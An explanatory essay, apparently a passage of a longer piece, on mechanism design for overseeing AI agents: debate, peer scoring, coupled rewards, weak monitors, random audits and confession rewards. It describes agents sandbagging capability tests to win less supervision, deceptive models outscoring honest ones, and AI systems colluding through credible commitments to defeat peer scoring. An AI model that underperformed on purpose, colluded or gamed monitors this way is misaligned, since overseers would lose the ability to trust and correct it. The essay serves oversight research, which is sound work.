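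Sometimes a judge can get every verdict right only by using a rule that leads the debater to exaggerate. Suppose seals are graded 1, 2 or 3, and the judge wants to approve only the 2s and 3s. The debater wants every seal approved and can exaggerate a grade by one without anyone noticing, but not by two. If the judge approves every reported 2, the debater will report 1s as 2s. If the judge approves only reported 3s, the debater will report 2s as 3s but can't do the same with 1s, so every verdict is right. No rule based on honest reports can achieve this, because it would have to approve an honestly reported 2 and would therefore also approve a 1 reported as a 2.

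The best rule can then be hard to find. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding it is NP-hard, even with only two outcomes and agents who all have the same preferences. No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case.

Documents that debaters can hide but not forge don't cause this problem. A debater with two letters can pretend to have one, a debater with one can pretend to have none, and the debater with two can also pretend to have none. When any pretence possible in two steps is also possible in one, rules under which debaters report honestly are enough.

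The developer still has to make honesty more rewarding than hiding evidence. In an earlier example, A had the log for every unsound seal, B had no copies, and A hid them all. Hiding a log turned a loss (−1) into a win (+1), so it was worth 2 points. If the developer gives A slightly more than 2 points for each log, A will hand them all over, and the judge's accuracy will rise from 70% to 100% without anyone inspecting the seal. However, A now scores slightly more from a leaking seal than from a sound one, which would give it a reason to let seals leak if it also maintained the pump.

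### Honesty and obedience

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a paper with funding from AISI, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) apply these ideas to AI agents. In their model, the designer doesn't know what an agent wants, what it can do or what it knows. The agent first reports on itself, and the designer responds with a plan and a schedule of rewards. The agent then learns more about the state and acts.

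The rewards must make it best for the agent to report honestly and then obey the plan. Deterring lying and disobedience separately isn't enough, because an agent might gain only by combining them. For example, it could pretend to be weak so that developers supervise it less, and then do something dangerous.

An agent can deliberately score below its ability on a test, but not above it. Bergemann and colleagues study how this affects developers who use test results to decide how much freedom to give an agent. If more capable agents are better aligned, developers can do as well as if they knew each agent's abilities and aims. If more capable agents are worse aligned, developers would like to give them less freedom, but the agents would then underperform on the tests, so testing is no better than setting one limit for all agents.

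If the designer can measure neither the agents' actions nor the state, rewards are useless with only one agent, but with two the designer can at least compare their reports.

### Scoring debaters on each other's reports

Suppose two debaters inspect opposite sides of a seal. Half of all seals are sound and look clean on both sides. The rest have a crack on one side, equally often on either. A debater that sees a clean side should think there is a 2/3 chance that the other side is clean too. A debater that sees a crack knows that the other side is clean. This is a numerical example from Bergemann and colleagues, adapted to the pump. Their mechanism works as follows:

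1. Each debater privately reports what it saw.
2. The developer looks up what a debater that saw this would expect the other to report.
3. The developer scores that expectation against the other's actual report. The formula is a *proper scoring rule*, under which forecasters get the highest average score by giving their true probabilities.
4. The developer cancels out whatever the debater would gain or lose from the verdict itself.

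| | Other reports "clean" | Other reports "crack" |
|---|---|---|
| **Debater reports "clean"** | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| **Debater reports "crack"** | 1 | −1 |

If the other debater is honest, a debater that saw a clean side gets an average reward of 5/9 for saying so and 1/3 for inventing a crack. A debater that saw a crack gets 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, in which the judge is always right without inspecting anything. The proof that debaters with opposed interests reveal nothing to such a judge doesn't apply, because these debaters no longer care who wins.

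The idea comes from work on auctions by Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean in the 1980s. According to *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019), if bidders' private information is correlated even slightly, a seller can typically design payments that take away all the profit the bidders would make from it. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, call this result a puzzle because it suggests that private information is often worthless to the people who have it. They list reasons the result may fail in practice, including collusion, risk aversion and limits on how much people can lose.

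Rewards must also be very large when what the debaters see is only weakly correlated. Suppose a debater that saw a clean side thinks there is a 51% chance that the other will report "clean", and one that saw a crack thinks there is a 49% chance. To deter a lie that would otherwise gain 2 points, the developer must multiply the scores by 2,500. A debater's reward then swings by 100 points depending on what the other reports. Bergemann and colleagues assume that rewards are free and unlimited, but a system in training would have to detect a 2-point difference in its average reward among swings of 100.

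### Does the developer know what debaters expect?

In step 2, the developer has to know what each kind of debater believes about the other. Lopomo and colleagues show that schemes of this kind can work with a little uncertainty about beliefs but not a lot. The schemes also fail if debaters that saw different things have the same expectations about each other, because the developer then can't use the scores to tell them apart.

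In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) replaced known beliefs with a small language model, which they call an expert. An answer scores well if reading it helps the expert predict another participant's answer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. The second round of training restored most of the accuracy lost in the first, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

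However, the questions came from public tests, so the models shared a lot of relevant knowledge. The correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge. Questions about hidden facts resemble general knowledge questions more than mathematics questions. When Qiu and colleagues compared one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models.

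### Collusion

Peer scoring usually has dishonest equilibria too. Suppose both debaters can see the whole seal. Honest reports always match, so each debater scores 1. But the reports also match if both debaters swap the labels, calling every sound seal unsound and every unsound seal sound, and then the judge is always wrong. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proved that in a large class of mechanisms, honesty can never score strictly higher than every such relabelling.

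Debaters can also coordinate on something irrelevant. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider students who mark each other's essays and could save effort by basing every mark on length. If a mechanism relies only on the students' reports, and its designer doesn't know in advance how their information is distributed, in some cases every student does better by marking on length than by marking honestly. Two debaters could similarly call a seal sound whenever the pump has an even serial number.

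Qiu and colleagues found that, in groups of four participants, deceptive models could outscore honest ones when at least half of the group was deceptive. Honest models mostly kept their advantage when the expert was much smaller. In a debate between two systems, one deceptive system makes up half of the group.

Bergemann and colleagues leave collusion for future work. AISI suggests that AI systems may collude better than people, because they might show each other some of their code to make a promise credible. In the example with two sides of a seal, debaters that always reported "clean" would earn 7/9 on average, compared with 2/3 if they were honest. Each would have an incentive to break this agreement, since reporting a crack would then earn 1, but the ability to make binding commitments would solve that problem. AISI also asks what it means for two models to be "independent", which many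 safety proposals require.

### Coupled rewards

Suppose two engineers each set the repair budget for one of two equally worn pumps. As in the earlier examples, the manager wants each budget to equal the wear, t. One engineer would like to spend 0.1 more than t and the other 0.1 less. The manager knows their biases are equal and opposite, but not how large they are. Bergemann and colleagues show how to bring both budgets close to t using rewards that depend only on the difference between the budgets.

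In this simple case, the reward penalises disagreement, for example by 4.5 times the square of the difference between the engineers' answers. Each engineer moves towards the other's answer until the loss from moving further from their own preference would exceed the reduction in the penalty. They settle at t + 0.01 and t − 0.01, and a larger penalty would bring them closer. If the biases have a more complicated relationship, the size of the disagreement reveals them, and the rewards can correct for them.

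The manager must know the relationship in advance. If both engineers actually want to spend 0.1 too much, they will both choose t + 0.1 and pay no fine. Bergemann and colleagues describe how to design coupled rewards when the relationship is unknown as an open problem.

The budgets reflect the wear, though the manager never measures it, because the engineers, unlike debaters with assigned answers, want their choices to depend on it. If a developer fined A and B for giving different probabilities that a seal was sound, A would still want a high number and B a low one whatever the seal's condition, so they would reach the same compromise for every seal.

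### A weak monitor for a strong agent

Bergemann and colleagues also study a strong agent that knows the state of the world and a weak monitor that doesn't. The monitor can see how biased the strong agent is, perhaps by reading its written reasoning, but may have a bias of its own.

Suppose an engineer knows how worn a pump is, and a supervisor knows the engineer's bias. The supervisor wants to spend 0.1 more than the manager does. The table shows the manager's average loss, measured as the squared error in the budget.

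| What the supervisor can do | Engineer has no bias | Engineer wants to spend 0.3 more |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the engineer's choice or impose a fixed budget | 0 | 0.090 |
| Choose which budgets to allow | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Choose the engineer's rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A supervisor who controls the rewards can remove the engineer's bias completely, but replaces it with their own.

To prevent this, the manager can limit the supervisor to a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias the engineer might have. The schedule for a bias of 0.1 charges the engineer 0.2 per unit of spending, which lowers the engineer's preferred budget by exactly 0.1, to t. A supervisor who wanted more spending could pretend that the bias was only 0.05, which would leave half of it in place. Each schedule therefore also rewards absurd budgets, such as 180% of the maximum, just enough to tempt the engineer if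 the supervisor has misreported the bias and the wear is extreme. If the supervisor reported 0.05, the engineer would choose the absurd budget for the most worn 5% of pumps. The supervisor would lose much more from this than they gained from the extra spending on the other pumps, so they report the bias honestly and the engineer spends t.

The manager needs to know only an upper limit on the supervisor's bias, but the supervisor must know the engineer's bias exactly, because an honest mistake also triggers the absurd budgets. If the supervisor mistakes a bias of 0.1 for 0.05, the manager's average loss is about 0.036, compared with 0.01 if nobody supervises the engineer.

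The next table compares what the three schemes need.

| Scheme | What the designer must know | Does the reward depend on the true state? | Who measures the state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer scoring | What each kind of agent expects the others to report | Only if the agents' own payoffs do, which they don't for the pump seal | Nobody, if the debaters' observations are correlated |
| Coupled rewards | How the agents' biases are related | No | The agents, who must want their actions to fit it |
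| Weak monitor | The form of the strong agent's preferences, and a limit on the monitor's bias | No | The strong agent, which must want its action to fit it |

Only peer scoring could work with debaters that have no stake in the truth, and it is also the scheme most exposed to collusion.

### Paying when the truth comes out

If developers will eventually learn the truth, they can avoid relying on agents' beliefs about each other. Suppose technicians open every pump after a year. A debater gives a probability that the seal is sound, and its reward is 1 minus the squared error. If the debater is 90% sure, it averages 0.91 by saying 0.9, 0.90 by saying 1, and 0.75 by saying 0.5.

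Bergemann and colleagues note that such scores can reveal what an agent believes about the state, but not what it wants or can do. The scores also reveal beliefs only about what the developer measures. If technicians record only whether the pump failed during the year, the debater has a reason to report honestly how likely it thinks a failure is that year, but no reason to mention a crack that will take two years to cause one.

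The debater shouldn't be able to avoid being scored. If technicians throw away every seal it calls unsound, nobody will discover its false alarms. The debater also shouldn't be able to make its own forecast come true. AISI's open problems include what to reward when a forecast changes the probability of the event it predicts.

Developers can't wait a year for every reward during training. They could use old cases with known outcomes, but they would have to hope the debater behaved the same way in cases that nobody will ever resolve. Once a system is in use, they can also adjust its permissions based on its record. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) extends the framework of Bergemann and colleagues to agents that act over time, and treats the rules an agent will face later as an incentive.

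### Random audits

A developer who can't check every case can check a few at random and fine liars. Suppose a debater will win by lying and lose by telling the truth. The truth scores −1. A lie scores 1 if nobody catches it. With probability q, an auditor catches the lie, and the debater loses and pays a fine of F. The average score from lying is:

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1 − F) = 1 − 2q − qF

Lying doesn't pay if this is at most −1, which requires F to be at least 2(1 − q)/q.

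| Chance of catching a lie (q) | Smallest fine that deters it (F) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 10% | 18 |
| 1% | 198 |
| 0 | No fine is large enough |

In an earlier example, a judge who inspected one seal in ten was right 73% of the time. With the same number of inspections and a fine of more than 18, a debater that knows the seal is unsound does better by admitting it, and the judge can be right every time. This works only if the rules let the debater concede, but most experiments force it to defend a false answer.

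The auditor can make the chance of a check depend on what the debater reports, as in the model used in *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022). Debater A never gains by falsely admitting that a seal is unsound, so the auditor needs to check only its claims that a seal is sound.

Auditors who make mistakes will sometimes fine honest debaters. If an auditor checks one claim in ten and is wrong 5% of the time, the fine has to be about 19, and a debater that truthfully defends a sound seal loses about 0.1 on average. Very rare audits are also hard to learn from. If auditors check only 1% of claims, a debater gets away with 99 lies for each one they catch.

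Audits may work better without peer scoring. Gao and colleagues compared two ways of rewarding students for marking work when only some of it can be checked against a trusted mark, such as a teaching assistant's. In both, students earn more for agreeing with the trusted mark when there is one. Otherwise, they earn either a score based on other students' marks or a flat reward. The flat reward needed no more checks than any peer-scoring method they considered, and it made honesty each student's best choice whatever the others did. Peer scoring gave students an incentive to go along with each other, which the checks also had to overcome. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that the theorem behind this comparison in effect assumes that peer scoring has no value of its own, so the result is unsurprising.

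Developers can also reward admissions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a method in which a model gives its main answer and then a separate account of what it did. A second reward depends only on whether this account is honest, so admitting to cheating on a test raises the model's reward. OpenAI accepts that a model could fool the system that judges confessions, but expects models to confess honestly because telling the truth is easier than constructing an elaborate lie. This is plausible when a lie has to account for a visible program or test result, but a debater that has seen a cracked seal can lie just by saying that it saw no crack.
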